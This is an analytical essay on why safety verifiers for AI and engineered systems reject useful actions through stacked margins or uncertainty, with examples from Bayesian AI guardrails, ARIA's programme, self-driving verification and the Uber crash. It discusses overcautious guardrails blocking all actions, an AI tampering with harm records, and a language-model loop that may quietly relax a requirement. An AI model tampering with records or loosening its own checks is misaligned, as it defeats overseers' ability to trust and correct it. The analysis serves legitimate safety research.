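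Suppose the monitor catches 99% of errors in time and the backup is always safe. The rate of uncaught errors is 0.00001 per step, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps rises to just over 99%. But if errors are as common as ε allows, the backup takes over in about 63% of runs, so the system meets the safety requirement but might not meet a requirement to finish the job. The backup also has to be able to control the system itself because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use.

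### Margins that several parties add separately

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. Several parties would then write parts of it, and each would have a reason to add a safety margin.

Suppose an AI system sets the target level of a reservoir. The dam overflows above 60 metres, and the town's water intake runs dry below 40. Changes in rainfall can move the actual level up to 5 metres above or below the target, so every target from 45 to 55 is safe. The flood agency allows for rainfall by setting a maximum level of 55. The dam's operator treats 55 as the level at which the dam overflows, allows for rainfall again and writes 50 into the specification. The verifier's world model also includes rainfall, so the verifier requires a target of 45 or less. The water company and the health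 regulator likewise raise the minimum level from 40 to 45 and then to 50, so the verifier also requires a target of 55 or more. The system could meet either requirement alone, but no target meets both.

In general, if the safe range runs from L to U and k margins of size δ come off each end, the remaining width is

U − L − 2kδ.

Here the width of the range is 20 − 10k metres, where k is the number of margins. One margin leaves a range of 10 metres, two leave only a target of exactly 50 metres, and three leave the range empty.

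The specification that reaches the verifier is infeasible. The conflict is false only in the sense that the parties' goals, avoiding floods and dry intakes, are compatible. It is approximation-induced because, if each party had recorded which uncertainty its margin covers, the engineer could count the rainfall once and still give everyone the protection they wanted. If the margins cover different problems, such as rainfall, a faulty gauge and a stuck gate, adding them up may be right, because all three could happen at once.

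False conflicts can arise when engineers replace requirements with ones that are easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" safety conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Let A and B be the sets of policies that meet two original requirements, and let A′ and B′ be the smaller sets that meet their conservative versions. A′ and B′ may have no policy in common even though A and B do.

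The parties could instead negotiate over the risks themselves before anyone sets a margin. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, treats this as an open research problem in its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann asks for ways to let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks. She also asks for quantitative bargaining methods that combine their preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known.

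### A guardrail that follows the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested how much is lost through this kind of caution in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their guardrail is a verifier that checks each action just before the AI takes it. Their world models are "theories", each with a posterior probability that reflects how well it fits the data so far. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm.

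They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is always safe, but then any far-fetched theory can block an action. They therefore look for the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

A hypothetical example with four theories about one action illustrates the options. In this example, the guardrail should reject any action with more than a 5% probability of harm.

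| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is the sum of the last column, 4.9%. A guardrail that uses this average accepts the action.

Bengio and colleagues' first rule uses the theory with the largest product, which is D. D predicts 90%, so the guardrail rejects the action. They prove that this rule eventually stops underestimating the true risk if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory is a candidate with a prior probability above zero.

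An agent that learns as it acts changes what it observes, so its observations don't come from one fixed distribution. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a second rule with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. It then uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories it keeps. In the example, α = 0.1 keeps A and B, so the estimate is 3% and the guardrail allows the action. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, so the estimate rises to 20% and it rejects the action. With α = 0.01, it keeps D as well, and the estimate is 90%.

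The guarantee for this rule holds because, in Bayesian learning, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The total that the guardrail compares this posterior with is at most 1. So if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every step, and the most pessimistic prediction on the list is therefore at least as high as the true risk.

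The experiment used a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both its list and a single hidden list of the same length had a one, and each draw added random noise. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable arms were therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

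Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails: their two rules, the weighted average, and a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory. They also varied the probability of harm above which a guardrail rejects an action.

- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the permitted risk was small. At a permitted risk of 10% per step it had many, because 25 steps at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion.
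- The weighted average had no explosions at a small permitted risk but many at a larger one, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- With α close to 1, the second rule rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were low, even when the permitted risk was larger. In between, it behaved much like the weighted average.
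- The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a low α, although its assumption about the data did not hold in this game.

A higher α has drawbacks. When α was large, the second rule usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The formal guarantee also requires a very small α. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values that small, the guardrail blocks almost everything.

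When the second rule rejects all ten arms but the cheating guardrail would allow one, the conflict between safety and reward is false and ignorance-induced. The study reports average explosions and rewards, so it doesn't show how often this happened. These conflicts are hard to escape because the agent learns only by pulling arms, and once the guardrail has rejected them all, the agent gets no new evidence that could reverse the rejection.

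Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. They ask whether anyone can bound how much this hampers the agent, and they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. In the example with four theories, suppose a mentor repeatedly takes the disputed action without harm. Theory D gives each harmless outcome only a 10% chance, so its probability falls quickly. Theory C gives each one an 80% chance and takes longer to rule out. With α = 0.01, the guardrail accepts the action after eleven harmless demonstrations. However, a mentor can't refute a theory that predicts harm only in situations the mentor never enters.

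Keeping a pessimistic theory can also be useful. Suppose harm means actual harm under one theory and *recorded* harm under another. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two. If α is small enough, the guardrail is likely to keep both. It can then reject an action that tampers with the records, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory.

### Is the world too complex to model?

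Some critics doubt that guaranteed safe AI can produce useful guarantees outside simple settings. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and data about initial conditions that are accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that one proposal involving human biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

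Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. The most worrying AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible if nobody could predict the world well enough. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

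The first reply protects soundness, but if the model reflects how poorly a system is understood, the guarantee may become too weak for any policy to pass. The second reply shows at most that accurate predictions are possible. A verifier also needs a model that people can check, and Dalrymple and colleagues say there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The third reply seems right, but a critic can accept it and still expect the explicit assumptions to rule out every useful policy.

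In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. Her example is a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 on a temperature. That bound is enough to certify a limit of 60, but it can't certify a limit of 40, even if the real temperature never rises above 35. A commenter under her post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, challenges her on this point, calling the claim that "non-vacuous" sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A set that contains every possible behaviour would be sound, but probably no useful policy could be verified against it.

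Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in the same discussion that engineers can choose designs that are easy to reason about. For instance, they can stop a DNA synthesis machine from making dangerous sequences by having it accept only sequences on a biosafety board's list. Nobody then has to predict which sequences harm people. Requiring a sequence to be on the list is a conservative condition in the sense described above. A researcher who needs a harmless sequence that isn't on the list faces a false conflict, but the board can resolve it by examining that one sequence.

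Agustin Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's claim that supporters expect failure rates of 0%, pointing out that the specification may allow some probability of harm. Such a specification is easier to meet, but someone still has to bound the probability, and the calculation with 1,000 steps shows how weak such a bound can be.

Later critics argue from theory. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports ongoing work proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Such results concern the worst case. Exact verification of neural networks is at least as hard in theory, yet the best tool in the 2026 competition solved 94% of its problems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict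 definitions. A safe system *never* makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one *always* matches or exceeds human capability. If the proof is correct, the three do conflict under those definitions, but the definitions are stricter than what people who would accept a small error rate need.

The two sides disagree less about software and hardware that engineers design themselves. Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes AI tools that produce formally verified software, although he doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. The dispute is mostly about systems that deal with people, language or biology, for which supporters have not yet shown a working example.

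### ARIA's programme after its revision

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards the less disputed area. In its original thesis of early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning for this.

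In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped selecting that team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and he thought many of the required capabilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann, the programme's director at the time of the revised thesis, writes that the £18 million has gone to mathematical and software tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

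The first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will attack each verified system. The current round opened on 4 September 2026 and closes on 31 October, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

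False conflicts should be less of a problem for software than for medicine or economics, because a program's rules are known exactly and the verifier has less uncertainty to cover with over-approximations. Many software models leave out physical attacks and careless users, though, and the guarantee covers only the attackers the team has described.

The revised thesis still covers physical systems. It includes plans for controllers that come with a monitor and a backup, with a guarantee for the combination, and for models that can represent both known probabilities and uncertainty without probabilities. It also mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Such a specification would resolve the case of the person who runs into a parked robot. Staying parked adds no harm compared with doing nothing, so at least one policy always passes. For scientific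 models in which causes are very uncertain, such as climate or epidemic models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

### Models that change during use

If a verifier rejects every policy because its model is too coarse or it has too little data, the model has to improve, and some of the evidence for that may become available only once the system is operating. Ammann's thesis calls for workflows in which people and AI systems update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more. The planned software would also store the counterexamples that make a proof fail and use them in the next search, much as counterexample-guided refinement does.

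*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes continuous verification. The agent keeps comparing its world model with the real environment and tracks how reliable its safety guarantee is. If the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier can direct the agent to explore critical areas, request more data or refine the model. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

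Delgrange writes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often static. They assume that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has already explored everything. He wants separate error estimates for different parts of the environment, updated as the agent works. In his example, a warehouse robot has trained in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data about the forklifts there. With local estimates, the verifier can refuse to certify the shortcut and still approve the corridor. A single estimate for the whole warehouse would have to be large enough for the shortcut, so the verifier might reject both routes.

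One existing method, safe policy improvement, starts from a policy that is already in use. It keeps a set of plausible world models and accepts a new policy only if it is provably no worse than the old one in all of them. If no new policy passes, the agent keeps using the old one, so an overly cautious verdict blocks an improvement but doesn't stop the agent. However, the guarantee is weak if the old policy is poor, and Delgrange notes that these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

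For entirely new situations, Delgrange proposes a loop between a language model and a verifier. The language model writes a small program that describes how the new environment might work, and the verifier checks it and returns counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the agent tries a policy based on it, and the new observations start the next round. He warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow and that errors may grow as the model or the specification drifts.

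The loop also lacks a safeguard found in ordinary counterexample-guided refinement, which removes a behaviour from the model only after showing that the exact system can't produce it. A language model's program is a hypothesis based on a few observations, so the program may leave out something that can happen. In Delgrange's example of a blocked corridor, the language model also rewrites part of the specification. If the verifier then approves a policy, an engineer has to check whether the loop corrected the world model or relaxed a requirement.

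## What is lost when a false conflict is settled by weakening a requirement?

An engineer who relaxes a requirement can usually get a policy approved at once, whether the conflict was real or false. A real conflict can't be resolved without relaxing one of the requirements, but if the conflict was false, the engineer has given up protection that a safe policy could have provided.

Let C′ stand for the policies that meet the weakened specification. A sound verifier still approves only members of C′({m*}), so an approved policy meets the weakened specification in the real system. But C′({m*}) can also contain policies that violate the original specification, so approval no longer proves that a policy meets the original requirements, though it may still meet them.

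### Ways of weakening a requirement

In the dosing example, the drug level is the dose divided by the clearance. The level must be between 10 and 20, but the doctor knows only that the clearance is between 1 and 2.5. The simplest way to weaken this specification is to drop a requirement. Without the minimum level, every dose up to 20 passes, including no dose at all.

Moving a threshold gives up less. If the doctor lowers the effective level from 10 to 8, the smallest permitted dose falls from 25 to 20, so a dose of 20 passes. At that dose, a patient with a clearance of 2.5 would reach a level of only 8 and be undertreated. The actual patient has a clearance of 1.4 and reaches 14.3, which meets the original requirement. Lowering the threshold doesn't harm this patient, but the doctor can't know that from the proof, and another patient with a higher clearance could be undertreated.

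A slack variable lets an optimizer adjust how far the thresholds move. The doctor allows levels from 10 − s to 20 + s and looks for the smallest s that makes some dose acceptable. The smallest s is 10/7, or about 1.43, which gives a dose of about 21.4. This dose is slightly toxic for a patient with a clearance of 1 and slightly too weak for one with a clearance of 2.5. If the doctor instead minimizes the sum of the two worst violations, the best dose is 20, which is never toxic. The choice of formula therefore determines which patients bear the risk, and an engineer may make that choice without noticing.

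The doctor could also accept a higher probability of failure. Suppose every clearance between 1 and 2.5 is equally likely, which the interval alone doesn't establish. The dose most likely to meet both requirements is 25, which fails for one patient in six. All of those failures are overdoses, because they occur at clearances below 1.25. A dose of 20 fails twice as often, but only because it is too weak for some patients. A single limit on the total probability of failure would favour the dose of 25, even if toxicity is much worse than undertreatment.

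An environment assumption doesn't change the wording of the requirements but restricts the cases in which they have to hold. If the doctor assumes the clearance is at most 2, a dose of 20 passes.

| What the doctor does | Dose | Levels for clearances from 1 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the effective level to 8 | 20 | 8 to 20 |
| Minimizes the largest violation | 21.4 | 8.6 to 21.4 |
| Accepts failure in one patient in six | 25 | 10 to 25 |
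| Assumes a clearance of at most 2 | 20 | 10 to 20 if the assumption holds, down to 8 if not |
| Measures a clearance of at most 2 | 20 | 10 to 20, because the test rules out higher clearances |

Three of the rows lead to the same dose, but only the measurement supports the original promise to the patient.

Switching a safeguard off is the bluntest way to weaken a requirement. Suppose a hospital's software blocks every prescription that it cannot prove safe. Turning the block off so that a doctor can treat one patient also lets through mistakes in other patients' prescriptions, which had nothing to do with the conflict.

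Exceptions can also remove more than intended. In *Spectra*, Maoz and Ringert (2019) describe a specification language and use it to program a Lego forklift. They required the forklift to keep delivering cargo, but had to weaken this because obstacles could block it repeatedly. The new version requires the forklift to keep dropping cargo, sensing a low obstacle or having its emergency switch pressed. The conflict was real, but the exception is so wide that a forklift that meets one low obstacle an hour satisfies the new requirement without ever delivering anything. A narrower version could require a delivery within a set number of unblocked steps.

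### Assumptions derived from a counterstrategy

Engineers don't have to invent environment assumptions themselves. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, derive them from the environment's winning plan. Their specifications have the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its requirements", and an infeasible one may simply lack an assumption that its author took for granted. Their algorithm works as follows:

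1. Draw the counterstrategy as a graph of states and transitions, ignoring for now what the signals in each state are.
2. Find statements that are true of every run through the graph. A run may always reach a certain state, always make a certain kind of transition, or always end up staying within a certain group of states.
3. Translate the states back into the environment's signals and negate each statement. The environment cannot obey the negated statement and still follow the counterstrategy, so each negation is a candidate assumption.
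4. Discard candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, and check whether any of the others makes the specification feasible. If none does, compute a new counterstrategy with a candidate added and repeat, up to a chosen depth.

One example is a lift that serves three floors and may move up only if somebody has pressed a button. The designer then adds a requirement to visit every floor again and again. This makes the specification infeasible, because the lift can't meet the new requirement if nobody ever presses a button.

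Every run of this counterstrategy stays forever in a state where no button is pressed. Negating this gives the assumption that somebody presses a button again and again, which makes the specification feasible. A second candidate, that somebody presses a button at the next step whenever none is pressed, also works. Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable because it demands less of the passengers. The algorithm rejects a third candidate as inconsistent.

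For each form of assumption and each choice of signals, the algorithm looks for the weakest assumption that rules out the counterstrategy. Even so, its suggestions can be absurd. In a test with the controller of a shared data bus, Alur and colleagues deleted a known assumption, that the devices receiving data repeatedly become ready. The algorithm recovered it but also suggested assumptions implying that a device never requests the bus after the first step, which would make the controller's job easier by removing requests it is supposed to handle. In another example, two of the suggestions barred the environment from ever using its "clear" signal, and Alur and colleagues warn that this may not match what the designer intended.

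### Facts, bets and assumptions that engineers can enforce

Maderbacher and Bloem's refinement loop adds assumptions that rule out only impossible behaviour, so they don't reduce protection. The lift assumption, however, rules out something that can happen, which is that passengers stop pressing buttons. If they do stop, the "if" part of the specification is false, and the lift satisfies the specification whatever it does.

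A consistency check cannot show whether an assumption is true. For example, "Somebody presses a button again and again" is consistent with everything known about the lift, and so is its negation. To decide between them, the engineer needs evidence from outside the specification, such as the laws of physics, the wiring or records of how people use the building.

Engineers can sometimes make an assumption true by changing the environment. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that must visit two rooms and avoid the door between them whenever it is closed. A heavy robot may be unable to stop in time if the door closes just in front of it. One repair given in the paper is to assume that the door does not close while the robot is within 1 metre. If people operate the door by hand, this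 assumption relies on their attention. An engineer could instead fit a sensor that holds the door open while the robot is that close, which would make the guarantee as reliable as the sensor.

DeCastro and colleagues generate such revisions automatically, and the revisions can restrict the robot's behaviour as well as the environment's. They acknowledge that the result may no longer capture the purpose of the mission, so their method explains each revision to the user in simple terms. Maoz and Ringert separate assumptions from requirements in the specification and let each be named. One assumption about the forklift is that its station sensor's reading does not change while the wheels are stopped. A reader who sees this written down can ask what happens if somebody pushes the forklift.

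### Cars that rely on traffic law

Verified driving depends on a large bet of this kind, that other road users will obey traffic rules. A verifier that allowed for everything other drivers could physically do, including any oncoming car crossing the centre line, could hardly approve driving on an ordinary road. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, therefore guarantee what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within traffic rules.

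Pek and Althoff describe one version of the method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner proposes a motion, and the verifier calculates every place that other road users could legally reach. It then finds the last moment the car could still avoid a collision, keeps the proposed motion up to that moment, and adds an emergency manoeuvre. The manoeuvre must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may carry out the plan only if the verifier has found both the part of the proposed motion to keep and the emergency manoeuvre.

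The calculation over-approximates how road users move. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), an article from the university where the method was developed, the modeled road users can move more freely than real cars and pedestrians, which also makes the models easier to compute with. This over-approximation is sound, but the calculation also assumes that road users obey the law, and that assumption may be wrong.

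The results are good within these limits. Pek and colleagues report that, in tests based on recorded urban traffic, the car executed only safe motions, even with a planner that ignored other road users. Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a real BMW, using foam obstacles and simulated traffic. The car stayed safe in all of them, even though some of the planned motions were deliberately bad, such as accelerating towards a foam car.

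They also measured how often the verifier would interfere with normal driving. A person drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, and they ran the verifier on the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, it checked 6,157 situations and failed to verify 101 of them, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each one by hand:

| Cause | Number | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
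| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | unjustified |
| Solver failed to find an existing manoeuvre | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle drove off the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

This is one of the few counts of false rejections by cause. The 14 solver failures are approximation-induced, and better software would remove them without changing any promise. The 18 cases of high uncertainty count as justified because a verifier must account for uncertainty, but some may still have been ignorance-induced false conflicts.

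The 33 cases with missing right-of-way rules are harder to classify. The verifier's predictions included other cars turning in front of the driver, although those cars had to give way. Adding the rules would remove these rejections, but the car's safety would then also depend on other drivers yielding.

The false rejections would have had little effect on the drive. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. However, the figures come from a single drive on a route where the driver mostly had the right of way.

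Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm* reports the researchers' caveat that the method works only if human drivers drive legally. If a collision happens anyway, Pek and Althoff write, they can prove that somebody else broke the rules. Such a proof establishes who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the people in the car. The method may protect them in more cases than it guarantees, because its prediction can adjust to a road user who is already misbehaving. In one experiment, the BMW swerved around a simulated pedestrian who walked into its lane without reacting to the car.

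### The suppressed second in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict her path correctly.

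The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for the first second of any emergency that required hard braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, although the operator received no alert. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

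The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives different reasons for two measures. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

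The delay settled an apparent conflict between two reasonable requirements, to brake hard for every real hazard and not to brake hard without one. The software could not distinguish real hazards from false alarms well enough to meet both, so Uber weakened the first requirement and relied on the operator to make up for it. Uber had also weakened that backup about five months earlier by going from two operators per car to one. The NTSB found that this operator was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time in motion looking down.

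Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking under that limit from the moment the software recognized the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 miles per hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber introduced later, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour.

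A more basic defect was that the world model did not include crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible pedestrian intention, although Uber trained its operators for such crossings and they encountered them routinely. Signs near the crash site prohibited crossing there. Assuming that everybody obeys the signs would have excluded Herzberg from the model, which shows how relying on lawful behaviour can fail.

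After the crash, Uber fixed the causes instead of trading one requirement against the other. According to the NTSB, the new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and allows for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber also shortened the delay in steps while checking the effects, then removed it.

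Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45. This is good evidence that the conflict was false at the lower speed. The NTSB describes simulations and a track test that recreated the crash at the original speed, but these don't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's built-in system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, repeated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo, with its emergency braking on, either avoided the dummy or slowed down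 significantly before hitting it.

### A reactor limit that stayed in place

US nuclear regulators faced a similar problem and changed the analysis instead of the limit. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling system has to keep the metal cladding around the fuel at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Rules from 1974 required applicants to show this with a deliberately pessimistic calculation, described in Appendix K to the licensing regulations. For example, applicants had to assume 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the reference standard gave. A reactor could therefore fail the calculation even if its cladding would stay well below the limit in a real accident.

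In 1988, after years of further research on such accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended section 50.46 of its regulations to allow a realistic calculation as an alternative, but kept the limit of 2,200 °F. Applicants who choose the realistic calculation must estimate the uncertainty in their results and show a high probability that the reactor stays within the limits.

Replacing a crude description of the accident with a more accurate one is mostly a refinement, because it leaves the requirement on the cladding alone. But the old padding also gave some protection against errors that nobody had thought of, while a realistic analysis covers only the uncertainties that the applicant has identified. An operator may also use the recovered margin to run the reactor at higher power, which can move the calculated temperature closer to the unchanged limit.

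### The people harmed by caution

Refusing approval can be worse than weakening a requirement. If the doctor gives no drug because no dose has a guarantee, the patient's level is 0, which is worse than the level of 8 that the weakened requirement allows.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable too. A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind, and other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking. It accepts that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will produce false alarms. It criticizes Uber for combining this delay with a system that wouldn't brake if braking could only soften an impact, and for having too few other safeguards.

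Nichols and Zeckhauser argue in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that regulators who rely on deliberately high estimates of risk can end up protecting fewer people. Suppose a regulator can afford to remove one of two hazards. Experts expect the first to kill 10 people a year and are sure that it kills no more than 12. They expect the second to kill 2, but can't rule out 40. Comparing the upper limits directs money towards the least understood hazard, so a regulator who does this removes the second and can expect to save 2 lives a year instead of 10.

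Caution also compounds when estimates are multiplied. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors with equally wide lognormal distributions, and an analyst sets each factor at a value it exceeds only 5% of the time. The true risk then exceeds the analyst's result only about 0.2% of the time. A decision-maker who asked for 95% confidence has unknowingly received 99.8%, and may reject policies that meet the intended standard.

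Nichols and Zeckhauser would have analysts estimate the expected harm and leave caution to decision-makers. This is good advice for comparing hazards, but an estimate of expected harm can't replace a guarantee. Expected harm can look acceptable because a disaster is unlikely, and some disasters are bad enough that people reasonably want stronger protection than an average provides.

A requirement may already include a safety margin. Suppose trials showed that the drug works from a level of 8, and a committee wrote 10 into the guideline to allow for unknown clearance. The verifier already checks the whole range of clearances, so using 10 as the threshold counts the same uncertainty twice, as the reservoir's operators did with rainfall. Lowering the threshold to 8 then corrects a mistake, and a dose of 20 is right for every patient in the range. But if the drug stops working below 10, the same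 change leaves some patients without effective treatment. The doctor has to find out where the 10 came from to know which is true.

### What to try before relaxing a requirement

Some repairs leave every requirement intact, so it makes sense to try them before those that do not. Within each group, the engineer can start with whatever costs least and rules out most. This gives a default order:

1. **Test the conflict.** The two-sided test, which also resolves the doubts about each cell in the controller's favour, can show early that refinement won't help. It is also worth checking at this stage whether two parties have added a margin for the same uncertainty.
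2. **Refine the model or the proof.** This uses only what is already known. Keeping the earlier positions of a relabelled object is one example, and fixing the solver in the Munich study would be another.
3. **Gather data.** In the dosing example, this means ordering the blood test.
4. **Allow feedback.** The doctor can adjust the dose to the measured drug level. This step comes later because it needs sensors and a policy that reacts, and the system has to be safe while it is still learning.
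5. **Relax a requirement.** This is necessary if the conflict is real, and may be necessary if the other repairs would take too long.

The order of the repairs can change. A blood test may cost less than a month of computing, and a seriously ill patient can't wait for either. In an emergency, the doctor can relax the requirement first and make the other repairs afterwards. Suppose the doctor gives a dose of 20 under the lowered threshold of 8 and measures the level the next day. If the level is 14.3, the clearance is 1.4 and the original requirement already holds. If it is 8, the clearance is 2.5, and the doctor can raise the dose to between 25 and 50. In both cases, the doctor can restore the original threshold of 10 after one day.

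Some relaxations are also safer than others. An assumption that engineers can enforce, such as a speed limit of 25 miles per hour in the car's software, is better than one they can only monitor. Monitoring is still better than having no way to notice a failure, as long as a backup can take over in time. Among assumptions of the same kind, the one that rules out the fewest behaviors of the environment keeps the most protection.

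To be able to reverse a relaxed requirement, engineers have to record the original requirement, the new one, the counterstrategy that prompted the change and the conditions under which the change is acceptable. They should also record who bears the added risk and what evidence would justify restoring the original. For Uber's delay, that evidence was a test in which shorter delays caused no additional false alarms. Engineers can plan such a test only if they know that false alarms were the reason for the delay.
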